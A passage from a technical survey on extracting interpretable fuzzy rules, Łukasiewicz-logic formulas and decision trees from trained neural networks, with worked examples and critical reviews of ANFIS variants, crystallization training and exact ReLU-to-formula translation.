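The conditions it joins can also fall far outside an input's range. The sigmoid reaches 0.9 at about 2.2, so one can read "w1·x1 is A" as "x1 is greater than about 2.2 / w1". If w1 is 0.5, this becomes "x1 is greater than about 4.4". When x1 only ranges from 0 to 1, no case comes close to satisfying this condition, yet it still affects the output because its degree moves between 0.5 and 0.62. Castro, Mantas and Benítez fixed this in 2002, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks by Means of Fuzzy Rules*. They revised the conditions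 to fit each input's range and modified the connective so that the rules still match the network exactly. They also worked out what the biases do in the rules and extended the method to networks with two or more hidden layers.

### Two rules for each tanh unit

Kolman and Margaliot (2005), in *Are artificial neural networks white boxes?*, avoid the unusual connective by using more rules. For a single unit with weighted sum z, they need two:

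- IF z is about 1 THEN y = 1
- IF z is about −1 THEN y = −1

Both memberships are Gaussians of width 1. At z = 0.5, the first rule has strength exp(−0.125) = 0.882 and the second has strength exp(−1.125) = 0.325. The weighted average is (0.882 − 0.325) / (0.882 + 0.325) = 0.462, which matches the hyperbolic tangent of 0.5.

This works for every z. If one expands the squares in the exponents, both strengths contain the factor exp(−(z² + 1) / 2), which cancels when one divides. What remains is

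y = (e^z − e^−z) / (e^z + e^−z)

which is the definition of the hyperbolic tangent. With centres at k and −k and a width of σ, the result is tanh(kz / σ²).

A hidden layer needs a rule for every combination of these conditions, so Kolman and Margaliot call the result the all-permutations fuzzy rule base. For example, a network with two hidden units might compute y = 1 + 3·tanh(z1) + 0.5·tanh(z2). Each rule's conclusion adds a unit's coefficient if the unit is "about 1" and subtracts it if the unit is "about −1". The last column gives each rule's share of the total strength when z1 = 0.5 and z2 = 0.25.

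| z1 is about | z2 is about | Conclusion | Share of strength (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 45.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 + 3 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 27.6 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 − 3 + 0.5 = −1.5 | 16.7 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 − 3 − 0.5 = −2.5 | 10.2 |

The average of the conclusions, weighted by these shares, is 2.51, which matches the network's output of 1 + 3 × 0.462 + 0.5 × 0.245 = 2.51.

A layer of m units needs 2^m rules, which is 64 for six units and 1,048,576 for twenty. Kolman and Margaliot therefore prune the rule base. They drop terms with small coefficients from the conclusions. In the example, removing 0.5·tanh(z2) halves the number of rules and changes the output by at most 0.5, because the hyperbolic tangent stays between −1 and 1. At the point in the table, the output changes from 2.51 to 2.39. They also delete rules that have little strength on the data. But deleting the last rule in the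 table, which has a share of 10%, would raise the output from 2.51 to 3.07. A rule is safe to delete only if its share is tiny on every input where it might matter, and training data can't establish this for unusual inputs.

*Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks Using the All-Permutations Fuzzy Rule Base* (Kolman and Margaliot, 2007) applied the method to a network that recognises digits on an LED display. *Knowledge extraction from a class of support vector machines* (Duenyas and Margaliot) showed that some support vector machines, a different kind of classifier, have an equivalent rule base of the same form.

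### Putting a person's rules into the network

In their monograph *Knowledge-Based Neurocomputing* (2009), Kolman and Margaliot stress that the equivalence holds in both directions. A person can therefore write the rules first and read off the weights. Suppose a technician wants a fan to run at about speed 10 when the temperature is about 25 degrees and at about speed 2 when it is about 15, with a Gaussian width of 5 for both conditions. The midpoints are 20 degrees and speed 6, and the same algebra as above gives

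speed = 6 + 4·tanh((temperature − 20) / 5)

This is a network with one hidden unit, which has an input weight of 0.2 and a bias of −4. At 25 degrees the network gives a speed of 9.05. The two rules give the same speed because the second rule still has some strength at that temperature.

With two hidden units, the technician can't choose the conclusions freely. In the table above, the first and last conclusions add up to 2, and so do the middle two. The two sums are always equal, because each coefficient appears once with a plus and once with a minus in each pair and so cancels out. The rule "Sound the alarm only if it is hot AND the pressure is high" would need conclusions of 1, 0, 0 and 0, which give unequal sums of 1 and 0. To express it, the technician needs another hidden unit whose weighted sum combines temperature and pressure.

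The more common way to insert fuzzy rules is Jang's ANFIS (adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system) of 1993, which lays out a TSK system as a network of five layers. The first layer computes the memberships, and the second multiplies them into rule strengths. The third divides each strength by the total, the fourth multiplies the result by the rule's conclusion, and the fifth adds up the results. Because every step is differentiable, backpropagation can adjust the centres and widths of the membership functions. Jang's faster procedure alternates between finding the best conclusions by least squares, with the membership functions fixed, and improving the membership functions by gradient descent, with the conclusions fixed.

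An expert can set any part of the fuzzy rules beforehand, including how many there are, the conditions in each, what counts as "high", and the conclusions. KBANN similarly converted a person's rules into starting weights, but its units stood for propositions that are true or false.

*Introducing ProsperNN* (Beck, Schemm and colleagues, 2024) describes a current implementation, a Python package for forecasting. Each input has three membership functions, "negative", "zero" and "positive". The user writes rules in a file, such as "IF x1 = zero AND x2 = negative THEN y = negative", and the program turns them into two matrices. One matrix records which conditions belong to which rule, and the other links each rule to its conclusion, with a starting weight of 1 for the chosen conclusion and 0 for the others. If x1 is zero to degree 0.88 and x2 is negative to degree 0.88, the rule holds to degree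 0.78. Training then changes the weights in the second matrix. Beck and colleagues interpret these weights as the model's degree of belief in each rule, which an expert can compare with their own.

That comparison needs some care because training also moves the membership functions, so "zero" may end up covering a wider range than the expert had in mind while the words of the rule stay the same. The published equations pass the degrees through a softmax, which exponentiates them before dividing by the total. With two rules, if one holds fully and the other doesn't hold at all, the second still receives 27% of the weight. Beck and colleagues' case study, on American economic data, uses the other three networks in the package, so it provides no evidence on whether the inserted rules improve a forecast.

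Prior knowledge can also restrict the membership functions while training determines the rules. Holena (2005), in *Extraction of Fuzzy Logic Rules from Data*, gives an example from brain recordings. The data contain a separate amplitude for every frequency, but neurophysiologists describe such recordings using four frequency bands. Holena requires the fuzzy sets to describe these bands and fixes limits outside which each set's membership is 0, so the rules the method finds use the experts' terms.

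### When training blurs the words

ANFIS training rewards only accuracy, and nothing in it keeps "low", "medium" and "high" apart. Gradient descent often widens the membership functions and moves them together until they overlap almost completely, and the words then no longer distinguish anything. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, try to prevent this with X-ANFIS. They measure how distinguishable two neighbouring fuzzy sets are by

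D = √((difference of centres)² + (difference of widths)²)

and add a third pass to each round of training. After the usual two passes, the program moves the centres so that D gets closer to a target of 0.5, leaving the widths alone. The obvious alternative is to add a penalty for overlap to the ordinary error, but Khaled and colleagues trained 500 such models for each data set, with different penalty weights, and found the compromise much worse. On data from a power plant, these models reached even half the target only when R², the share of the variation in the target that a model accounts for, fell below 0.8.

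They also replaced the Gaussian with the Cauchy curve, 1 / (1 + ((x − c) / γ)²), because it falls off more slowly. Narrow fuzzy sets are easier to tell apart, but Gaussians that start out narrow make training unstable. With a starting width of 0.0625, the Gaussian model's R² on the power plant data was −3.94, far worse than always predicting the average. The Cauchy model reached 0.94 with the same starting width.

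The main experiment used nine public data sets and models with five rules. X-ANFIS had an average D of 0.50 on all nine.

| Data set | D, ANFIS | R², ANFIS | R², X-ANFIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Concrete strength | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Bike hire, daily | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Bike hire, hourly | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
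| Power plant | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Superconductivity | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Steel industry energy | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Only the airfoil model loses much accuracy. Some of the differences may be due to the change from Gaussian to Cauchy curves, because the ordinary ANFIS models kept the Gaussian.

The 0.50 is harder to interpret. Khaled and colleagues scale every input to the range from 0 to 1 and keep the centres within it, so five neighbouring centres are at most 0.25 apart on average. If the centres are evenly spaced, neighbouring sets can reach a D of 0.5 only if their widths differ by about 0.43. D also counts a narrow set as distinct from a wide one with the same centre, although a reader could hardly call one "low" and the other "medium". A high D therefore doesn't guarantee that such words fit the sets. Khaled and colleagues ran into a related limit with 50 rules, where they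 could keep the sets distinguishable only by leaving part of the range uncovered or giving up sensible meanings.

### Keeping the number of rules down

A fuzzy system with d inputs, p fuzzy sets per input and a rule for every combination needs p^d rules. With three sets per input, four inputs need 81 rules and 30 inputs need about 206 trillion. Clustering the training data and writing one rule per cluster avoids this, but Wu and colleagues note that clusters become less reliable as the number of inputs grows, and every rule still has a condition for each input.

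*KANFIS* (Yong, Pei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the product of memberships with a sum. Each rule adds up one curve per input, and each curve is a sum of a few membership functions. The number of parameters then grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Two extra terms in the training objective are meant to keep the rules readable. Each rule has a number between 0 and 1 for every input, which controls whether the rule uses that input, and the first term penalises values near the middle of this range. The second term penalises pairs of rules that tend to be strong on the same examples.

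Yong and colleagues' table doesn't quite support their claim that KANFIS outperforms every competitor. On the power plant data, one version of KANFIS has a typical error of 3.95 megawatts, against 4.00 for ANFIS and 3.93 for KAN, a network with learnable curves on its links. On spam detection, KANFIS is right in 93.9% of cases, against 91.8% for an ordinary network and 88.3% for an ANFIS that starts from clusters. An ANFIS with a full grid of rules can't run on the spam data. On breast cancer data, KANFIS scores 99.1% and the cluster-based ANFIS 97.4%. These percentages fit a test set of 114 patients, which would make the difference two patients.

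The extra terms reduced the number of inputs per rule by up to 63.94%, with the largest reduction on the spam data. That data set has 57 inputs, and without the terms the rules tended to use all of them, so the average rule still has about 20 conditions. Rules may stay this long partly because the first term penalises only indecision about whether to use an input. A rule that firmly uses every input incurs no more of this penalty than a rule that firmly uses one. A stronger setting of the terms lowered accuracy on the breast cancer data to 94.7%, with five more patients misclassified.

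The sum also limits what a single layer of KANFIS can compute. Yong and colleagues claim to prove that such a layer can approximate any continuous function, but it can't even represent "and". The layer adds up functions of one input each, so its outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as its outputs at (0, 1) and (1, 0). For "and", these totals are 1 and 0. The proof fails at its first step, where it assumes that a suitable sum exists. Several layers would remove the limitation, but the later rules would then have conditions on hidden units again. Yong and colleagues often found a single layer sufficient in practice.

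### Does an equal function explain anything?

Benítez, Castro and Requena presented their result as a reason to stop regarding networks as black boxes. But equality only means that the rules and the network give the same output for each input. A table of weights also describes the network exactly, and nobody calls that an explanation. The rules explain more only if their form helps the reader understand the network, and the three correspondences differ a good deal in this respect.

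Radial-basis rules are the easiest to understand. A rule such as "IF x1 is about 3 AND x2 is about 7 THEN y = 12" describes a typical case and what the network does near it, which a person can follow if there are few inputs and few rules. But this correspondence between networks and rules applies to the fewest networks.

There are few sigmoid rules, but each is hard to read. A doctor who is used to likelihood ratios might find the interactive or natural, because weighing independent pieces of evidence by Bayes' rule also involves multiplying odds. But it is not a connective of ordinary fuzzy logic. In established fuzzy logics, "and" leaves a degree unchanged when combined with 1, and "or" does so with 0, whereas the interactive or does so with 0.5. Eight years after the 1997 paper, Holena observed that every existing method for extracting rules in these established logics used a network built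 for the purpose. This does not contradict Benítez, Castro and Requena, because their rules use the interactive or. Holena shows that one could in principle extract formulas in the established logics from ordinary networks, by approximating them with networks made of straight-line pieces, but the computation would grow doubly exponentially.

For tanh networks, the rule base can be far larger than the network. A network with twenty hidden units computes twenty weighted sums, which the translation turns into more than a million rules with conditions on those same sums. Wu and colleagues note that fuzzy systems are hard to interpret when they have many rules or when an input activates too many rules at once. The all-permutations rule base has both problems. A Gaussian never reaches 0, so every rule has some strength on every input. Pruning can help a great deal, but the pruned rules are only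 an approximation, so their fidelity needs measuring, as it does for rules extracted by other methods. Because the equivalence provides a known starting point, one can calculate beforehand the most that the output could change if a term is dropped from the conclusions, which tree-based staged extraction does not allow.

KANFIS shows that even short rules can mislead. One of the rules that Yong and colleagues print for the power plant begins "V is LOW & AP is MED & RH is HIGH", where V is the exhaust vacuum, AP the air pressure and RH the humidity. The formula behind it is

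0.3070 × (2.96 × V is low + 0.14 × AP is medium + 0.16 × RH is high)

If only the first condition holds, the rule contributes 91% of its maximum, whereas an engineer who took the "&" literally would expect it to contribute nothing. In Yong and colleagues' medical example, the rule "Age is HIGH" has a negative weight for high risk (−0.3013), but they interpret it as confirming that advanced age increases risk. This could be right if old age lowers the scores for the other risk levels even more, but they don't print those scores. They judged the rules by finding textbook passages that agreed with them, and almost any rule would pass that test if interpreted this generously. Neither they nor Khaled and colleagues asked people to use the rules, for instance to predict what the model would do in a new case.

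In *HyperANFIS*, the latest successor to ANFIS, Pei, Su and colleagues (2026) place the rules in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which the room around a point grows exponentially with distance. Their model is more accurate than ordinary ANFIS on all five data sets in their main comparison, with 98.5% against 91.5% on breast cancer data. They convert each rule's centre back into ordinary measurements so that a person can read it, but they acknowledge that the centre doesn't mark the rule's boundary in terms of single inputs. The rule's strength depends on one curved distance that involves all the inputs together, so the printed rule doesn't show exactly when it applies, and anyone who wants to know has to repeat the whole calculation.

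## Reading a network as a formula in Łukasiewicz logic

In Łukasiewicz logic, a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1, and the connectives are sums clipped to that range. A unit with the activation function ψ(z) = min(1, max(0, z)) also computes a clipped sum, so some networks of such units are already logical formulas. Their connectives belong to an established logic, unlike the interactive-or that sigmoid units need, and a reader can work out the network's exact output from the printed formula.

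### The connectives

| Connective | Reading | Value | At x = 0.8, y = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬x | not x | 1 − x | 0.2 |
| x ⊗ y | x and y | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0.4 |
| x ⊕ y | x or y | min(1, x + y) | 1 |
| x ⇒ y | if x then y | min(1, 1 − x + y) | 0.8 |

If x and y are each 0 or 1, these agree with ordinary logic. Values in between can give unintuitive results. Joining two statements with ⊗ gives 0 if each is true to degree 0.5. A conjunction of ten conditions, each true to degree 0.9, is also 0, because the ten shortfalls of 0.1 add up to 1. Repeating a condition makes it stricter, since 0.8 ⊗ 0.8 is 0.6.

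### Matching a unit to a connective

Castro and Trillas pointed out in 1998 that a clipped unit with suitable weights is exactly one of these connectives. Suppose a unit has p weights of 1 and n weights of −1, and its other weights are 0. Its bias b then decides what it computes:

- if b = 1 − p, the unit is the conjunction (⊗) of its inputs, with "not" in front of every input whose weight is −1
- if b = n, it is the disjunction (⊕) of the same conditions

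A conjunction adds the truth values of its n + p conditions and subtracts n + p − 1. Each of the n negated inputs contributes 1 − x, so together they add a constant of n, and the total constant is n − (n + p − 1) = 1 − p. A disjunction subtracts nothing, so its constant is n.

In the example network, h1 = ψ(x1 + x2 − 1) has two positive weights and a bias of −1, so it is x1 ⊗ x2. The unit h2 = ψ(x3 − x2) has one weight of each sign and a bias of 0, which makes it ¬x2 ⊗ x3. The output unit has two positive weights and a bias of 0, so it is h1 ⊕ h2. Substitution gives

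y = (x1 ⊗ x2) ⊕ (¬x2 ⊗ x3)

At (0.8, 0.6, 0.9), the first conjunction is 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4 and the second is 0.4 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.3. Their disjunction is 0.7, which equals the network's output without any rounding. At (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), where the true-or-false version of this formula wrongly gave "yes", the Łukasiewicz version gives 0.2, as the network does.

The formula looks just like the true-or-false one, but a reader can't simplify it by the same laws. In ordinary logic, "if x2 then x1, else x3" is equivalent to (¬x2 ⊕ x1) ⊗ (x2 ⊕ x3). In Łukasiewicz logic, at (x1, x2, x3) = (0.8, 0.6, 0.9), this second version equals 1, while the original formula equals 0.7.

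### Which functions have a formula

McNaughton proved in 1951 that a function taking inputs between 0 and 1 to an output between 0 and 1 has a formula in Łukasiewicz logic if and only if it is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces whose coefficients and constants are whole numbers. For example, max(0, 3x − 2) has the formula x ⊗ x ⊗ x. The function x/2 has no formula, because every connective outputs 0 or 1 when its inputs are all 0s and 1s, but x/2 is 0.5 when x is 1.

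*Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) traces how logicians later removed this restriction. Amato, Di Nola and Gerla covered networks with fractional weights with a version of the logic that can divide a truth value by a whole number. Di Nola, Gerla and Leustean covered all real weights by allowing multiplication by any real number. The correspondence stays exact, but a formula full of terms such as "0.3717 times x2" is no easier to read than the table of weights.

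### Training towards whole numbers

Ordinary training doesn't produce whole-number weights, as *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (2024) points out, so anyone who wants a plain formula has to steer the weights there. Leandro (2016), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction Using Łukasiewicz Logics*, a paper that first appeared in 2009, does this as follows:

1. Train a small network of clipped units with the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, which mixes gradient descent with larger steps based on the curvature of the error. After every update, nudge each weight towards a whole number.
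2. If the error stays high, start again with new random weights or a larger network.
3. Round the weights and biases, and return to training if the rounded network performs badly.
4. Prune the links that contribute least to accuracy.
5. Read each unit by its bias, and find an approximate formula for any unit that matches neither condition.

The nudge replaces a weight w between 0 and 1 by cos²((1 − w) × π/2). Applying it twice takes 0.8 to 0.90 and then 0.98, and 0.3 to 0.21 and then 0.10. Leandro calls the process crystallization.

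Leandro first tested whether the procedure could recover known formulas from their truth tables. For one formula with six variables and four truth values, the table had 4,096 rows, and the procedure found an equivalent formula. It found only approximations for some formulas, which needed more layers than the program allowed.

The second test used 8,124 descriptions of edible and poisonous mushrooms. After narrowing 111 yes-or-no attributes down to a handful, the procedure produced

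(A2 ⊗ ¬A5 ⊗ A7) ⊕ (A2 ⊗ A4 ⊗ ¬A7)

where each A is a property of the mushroom. This misclassified 48 cases, and a longer formula misclassified 32. Leandro gives the accuracies as 98.9% and 99.2%, which fit the 4,208 edible mushrooms. Over all 8,124 they would be 99.4% and 99.6%. The paper mentions no separate test set, so these figures describe how well the formulas fit the data they came from.

### Units that match no connective

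A unit with whole-number weights is not always a conjunction or a disjunction. The unit ψ(x2 + x3 − x1) has two positive weights and one negative, so it would need a bias of −1 to be a conjunction or 1 to be a disjunction, but its bias is 0. When the inputs are 0 or 1, it is an M-of-N rule that is on when at least two of {not x1, x2, x3} hold. In general, a unit with n negative weights and bias b is on when at least n − b + 1 of its conditions hold. Conjunctions (all of N) and disjunctions (at least one of N) are the two extremes, and Leandro calls everything in between "un-representable".

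For such a unit, the program tries every way of splitting it into a tree of two-input units. Different splits of the example give x3 ⊕ (¬x1 ⊗ x2) and ¬x1 ⊗ (x2 ⊕ x3), each of which is wrong on one of the eight combinations of 0s and 1s. The program picks the candidate with the highest similarity

λ = e^(−average difference from the unit)

Here both candidates score e^(−1/8) = 0.88. The scale is flattering, because even a formula that is wrong on every case would score 0.37.

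The term "un-representable" is also too strong. The unit is continuous, with linear pieces and whole-number coefficients, so McNaughton's theorem guarantees that an exact formula for it exists. Leandro's splitting can't find one because it uses each input only once.

### Deeper networks and three ways to train them

Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, tries to take the method beyond small, shallow networks. The new architecture borrows the skip connections of residual networks, which add a layer's input back to its output. If h is one of the values entering a block and F is the matching output of the inner layer, the block computes

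new value = ψ(F + h + b)

The unit that merges F and h gives each a weight of 1. By the bias conditions, it computes F ⊗ h when its bias b is −1 and F ⊕ h when b is 0, whatever the weights inside F. Any other whole-number bias makes its output constant.

This holds only if F lies between 0 and 1, which the block's definition assumes but a linear layer doesn't guarantee. With F = −0.5, h = 0.8 and b = 0, the merged value is 0.3, which is less than h, whereas a disjunction must be at least as true as each of its parts. The theorem also covers only the merging, and a formula such as F ⊗ h explains little if nobody can read F.

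Leandro compares three training strategies:

- Levenberg–Marquardt with skip connections. The new version corrects an error in the 2009 algorithm, which could make updates hundreds of times larger than the weights themselves.
- Straight-through estimation. The network computes with weights of −1, 0 or 1 but keeps a real-valued copy of each. Training adjusts the copies as though the rounding had not happened.
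- Proximal regularization. After an initial period of ordinary training, the error gains two penalties, one proportional to |w| and one proportional to w²(1 − w²).

The last penalty is meant to draw weights to −1, 0 and 1. It is 0 at those values and largest near ±0.71, but it turns negative beyond 1. A weight of 1.2 therefore has a lower penalty than a weight of 1, so the term pushes large weights outwards, and only a final clamping step brings them back.

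The nudging has a similar flaw. Near the end of training, the program raises the cosine to the powers 2, 4, 8 and 16 in turn. This pulls every fraction towards 0, although the higher powers are meant to come closer to rounding. A weight of 0.6 should round to 1, but this schedule brings it to practically 0.

### Results on six data sets

The table gives test accuracy over ten trials, with standard deviations.

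| Data set | Levenberg–Marquardt, skip connections (%) | Straight-through (%) | Proximal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 66.8 ± 2.8 | 66.5 ± 4.0 | 66.0 ± 0 |
| Heart disease | 57.0 ± 13.5 | 60.7 ± 10.1 | 60.0 ± 0 |
| MONK-1 | 56.5 ± 21.8 | 60.0 ± 12.5 | 55.8 ± 12.5 |
| MONK-2 | 63.1 ± 24.3 | 70.4 ± 7.0 | 67.1 ± 0 |
| MONK-3 | 71.4 ± 21.2 | 63.2 ± 16.1 | 47.2 ± 0 |
| Breast cancer | 63.2 ± 0 | 57.2 ± 12.0 | 63.2 ± 0 |

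These results are poor. The proximal method's zero spread on five data sets means that it collapsed, and Leandro acknowledges that those networks give every case the same answer. On MONK-3, which has two classes, that answer is right only 47.2% of the time, so the networks chose the less common class. The other two methods are seldom much better than a constant answer.

The mushroom figures are especially puzzling after the 99% reported in 2009. The 2026 data set has 12,374 cases, 4,250 more than the public one. In the earlier work, Leandro had added artificial "poisonous" cases by halving the truth values of real mushrooms. If the extra cases are of this kind, always answering "poisonous" would be right 66.0% of the time, and none of the three methods learned anything useful. But the paper lists the two classes as equally common, which doesn't fit this explanation.

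Leandro draws attention to two formulas from single trials. On MONK-3, an artificial problem about 432 possible robots, a network trained with Levenberg–Marquardt gave

¬(body shape ⊕ jacket colour)

with an accuracy of 97.2%. As printed, the formula leaves out which shape and which colour it means, and nobody can apply it without them. The standard definition of the problem accepts robots whose body is not octagonal and whose jacket is not blue, and also any robot with a green jacket and a sword. A formula that captures only the first part misses exactly 12 of the 432 robots, or 2.8%. Leandro attributes the missing 2.8% to noise in the labels, but an incomplete rule explains it better. It is still a good result for a formula this short. The average over the ten trials was 71.4%, however, so a user can't count on getting it.

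The second formula predicts heart disease. After moving the negations inwards, it becomes

disease = (blood pressure ⊕ ST depression ⊕ blocked vessels) ⊗ (¬maximum heart rate ⊕ blocked vessels ⊕ no chest symptoms)

ST depression is a change in the heart's electrical trace during exercise. Each measurement runs from 0 to 1. For a patient with a blood pressure of 0.27, a maximum heart rate of 0.79 and none of the other signs, the brackets equal 0.27 and 0.21, so the formula gives 0 and the patient is classified as healthy, a calculation a doctor can check by hand. Leandro notes that all five inputs are established predictors of heart disease.

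The accuracy claimed for the formula is hard to reconcile with the paper's table. Leandro reports 85.0% on the test patients and says that the formula came from a proximal trial, but the table gives the proximal method 60.0% with no spread over ten trials, so a trial that scored 85.0% can't be one of those ten. It may come from a separate run, but the paper doesn't mention one. The sensitivity and specificity reported with the 85.0% fit a test set of 60 patients, 36 of them healthy, rather than the 61 patients that the paper states. Calling all 60 healthy would also give an accuracy of exactly 60.0%.

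The paper also counts how often each strategy ends with whole-number weights. The straight-through and proximal methods do so in every trial, which is guaranteed because both round the weights at the end. The count for Levenberg–Marquardt ranges from none of the ten trials on breast cancer to all ten on MONK-3. Adding skip connections raised its count on heart disease from 0 to 9, but the resulting networks were less accurate than always predicting "healthy".

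### An exact formula for any whole-number ReLU network

The 2024 paper's algorithm finds exact formulas for ordinary ReLU networks where Leandro's splitting gives approximations. The weights and biases must be whole numbers, though not necessarily −1, 0 or 1, and the network's output must stay between 0 and 1 for inputs in that range. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) describe the algorithm in three steps in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*.

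The first step replaces ReLU units by clipped ones. If a unit's weighted sum z can be as high as 2, for instance, then

ReLU(z) = ψ(z) + ψ(z − 1)

At z = 1.6 this is 1 + 0.6. A unit that can reach 5 needs five clipped units.

The second step finds a formula for each clipped unit by lowering its weights one at a time. Let f be the weighted sum including the bias, and let g be the same sum with the weight on x1 reduced by 1. If that weight was at least 1, then

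ψ(f) = (ψ(g) ⊕ x1) ⊗ ψ(g + 1)

The identity ψ(f) = ¬ψ(1 − f) turns negative weights into positive ones. The program repeats this until only constants and single inputs remain. Any input with a positive weight can serve as x1.

Take the unit ψ(x2 + x3 − x1), which Leandro could only approximate. Reducing the weight on x2 from 1 to 0 leaves g = x3 − x1. By the bias conditions, ψ(x3 − x1) is ¬x1 ⊗ x3 and ψ(x3 − x1 + 1) is ¬x1 ⊕ x3. The unit is therefore exactly

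((¬x1 ⊗ x3) ⊕ x2) ⊗ (¬x1 ⊕ x3)

With all three inputs at 0.5, the unit computes 0.5. In the formula, the first bracket is 0 ⊕ 0.5 = 0.5, the second is 1, and 0.5 ⊗ 1 = 0.5. To match the unit exactly, the formula has to use x1 and x3 twice each.

The third step substitutes the formulas into one another, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain.

### Different formulas for the same function

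Two networks with different weights, or even different numbers of layers, can compute the same function, though their formulas may look quite different. Zhang and Bölcskei prove that two networks compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 if and only if one can turn the first network's formula into the second's by applying the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic finitely many times. Their proof relies on a completeness theorem that Chang proved in the 1950s, by which the axioms can transform any formula into any other with the same truth values.

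The theorem applies to networks that meet four conditions, which exclude obviously superfluous parts:

- every hidden unit is on for some input
- every hidden unit is off for some input
- no two units in a layer compute the same thing
- every hidden unit has at least one non-zero outgoing weight

The example network meets all four. Neither its hidden units nor their sum ever exceeds 1, so it works the same with ReLU units and no clipping at the output. Zhang and Bölcskei also extend the theorem to fractional and real weights by adding axioms for division and multiplication.

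Rewriting can expose a part of a network that does nothing. One of their examples has the formula

(x ⊗ y) ⊕ ((¬x ⊗ y) ⊗ (x ⊗ ¬y))

The axioms allow reordering the second half to (x ⊗ ¬x) ⊗ (y ⊗ ¬y). Since x ⊗ ¬x is always 0, this half is 0 and only x ⊗ y remains. The network therefore computes the same function as a single unit, even though it has several. Direct calculation also shows that the second half is 0, because ¬x ⊗ y is positive only when y is larger than x, and x ⊗ ¬y only when x is larger than y, so the two are never both positive.

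Other rewrites involve several layers at once. The formulas x2 ⊕ (x1 ⊗ ¬x2) and x1 ⊕ ¬(¬x2 ⊕ x1) come from two different networks, and both give the larger of x1 and x2. Converting one into the other means merging two layers into a single formula, applying an axiom and splitting the result into layers again. The intermediate stages don't correspond to any network in the usual sense, so Zhang and Bölcskei keep a graph with a formula at each unit rather than one long string. Under their four conditions, this graph is enough to rebuild the original network exactly.

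The theorem means that any shorter equivalent of an extracted formula can be derived from it using the axioms, but it gives no method for choosing which axiom to apply next. A short formula can also be hard to read, since few people would recognise x2 ⊕ (x1 ⊗ ¬x2) as "the larger of x1 and x2".

### How long the formulas get

As in DeepRED, substitution can make the final formula enormous. If a network has four hidden layers of ten units and every unit uses all ten units below it, the formula contains at least 10,000 copies of first-layer formulas. Replacing ReLU units with clipped units makes it larger still. Preto and Finger (2026) point out in *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks* that a unit whose output can reach 1,000 becomes about a thousand clipped units, although 1,000 can be written in only ten binary digits.

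Their alternative rescales each unit so that its output stays between 0 and 1, which keeps the number of units the same. It then gives every unit its own variable and adds side conditions that relate the variables. To express z = x/3, for example, it requires z ⊕ z ⊕ z to equal x and z to be at most 1/3. The second condition is needed when x is 1, because any z from 1/3 upwards would satisfy the first. Such conditions also make fractional weights possible in plain Łukasiewicz logic.

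The resulting description grows only polynomially with the size of the network. On randomly generated networks, the method did much better than two older ones. One of these lists the network's linear regions, whose number can grow exponentially. But a reader of the new description has to solve for all the hidden variables together, and Preto and Finger concede that large formulas aren't necessarily suitable for people to interpret. They see a more immediate use in having programs verify properties of the network.

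### Turning a person's formula into a network

The correspondence also works in the other direction, because any Łukasiewicz formula can become a network with one unit per connective. The rule "sound the alarm only if it is hot and the pressure is high", which the tanh rules of the previous section could not express with two hidden units, takes a single clipped unit here:

alarm = ψ(hot + high pressure − 1)

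When the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, conjunctions built from clipped units don't weaken from layer to layer, unlike those built from KBANN's sigmoid units. With partial truths, an expert has to accept that the result of ⊗ can be 0 even when both inputs are partly true. For example, if it is hot to degree 0.5 and the pressure is high to degree 0.5, the alarm stays at 0.

Further training on data would usually move the weights away from whole numbers, so the network would need another round of crystallization before anyone could read it as a plain formula. The expert could then compare the new formula with the original, much as Towell and Shavlik compared rules before and after training. Leandro presents insertion as one of the method's advantages, but neither paper tests it. The truth-table experiments start from known formulas, but they train the network only on the tables and never build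 the formulas into its weights. Zhang and Bölcskei prove that the translation works, and Preto and Finger run their experiments on random networks. None of this work reports a trial in which an expert supplied the knowledge, so it remains unknown whether starting from a person's formula would help these networks as much as biologists' rules helped KBANN.

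## Growing a decision tree recursively from a trained network

Łukasiewicz formulas can match a network exactly, but only if its weights suit the logic, and the formulas soon become too long to read. A program can grow a decision tree from a network with any weights and any activation function, and the user can stop it while the tree is still small enough to read. However, such a tree usually only approximates the network.

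### One test at a time

At each step, most tree learners choose the test with the largest information gain, which measures how much a test reduces uncertainty about the answer. If a share p of the cases has the answer "yes" and a share q has "no", the uncertainty is the entropy

entropy = −(p × log₂ p + q × log₂ q)

Entropy is 1 bit when the answers are evenly split and 0 when they are all the same. The gain is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy of the groups it produces, weighted by their sizes.

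The example network computes "if x2 then x1, else x3" when its inputs are exactly 0 or 1. It outputs "yes" for four of the eight possible inputs, so the entropy starts at 1 bit.

| Test | "Yes" when the input is 1 | "Yes" when the input is 0 | Entropy afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| x2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0 |
| x3 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.811 | 0.189 |

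A greedy program therefore starts with x1 or x3. If it starts with x1, the network's output is "x2 or x3" on one side and "x3 and not x2" on the other. Each side needs two more tests and ends in three leaves, so the tree has five tests and six leaves. A tree that starts with x2 needs only three tests and four leaves, because x1 alone determines the output on one side and x3 alone on the other.

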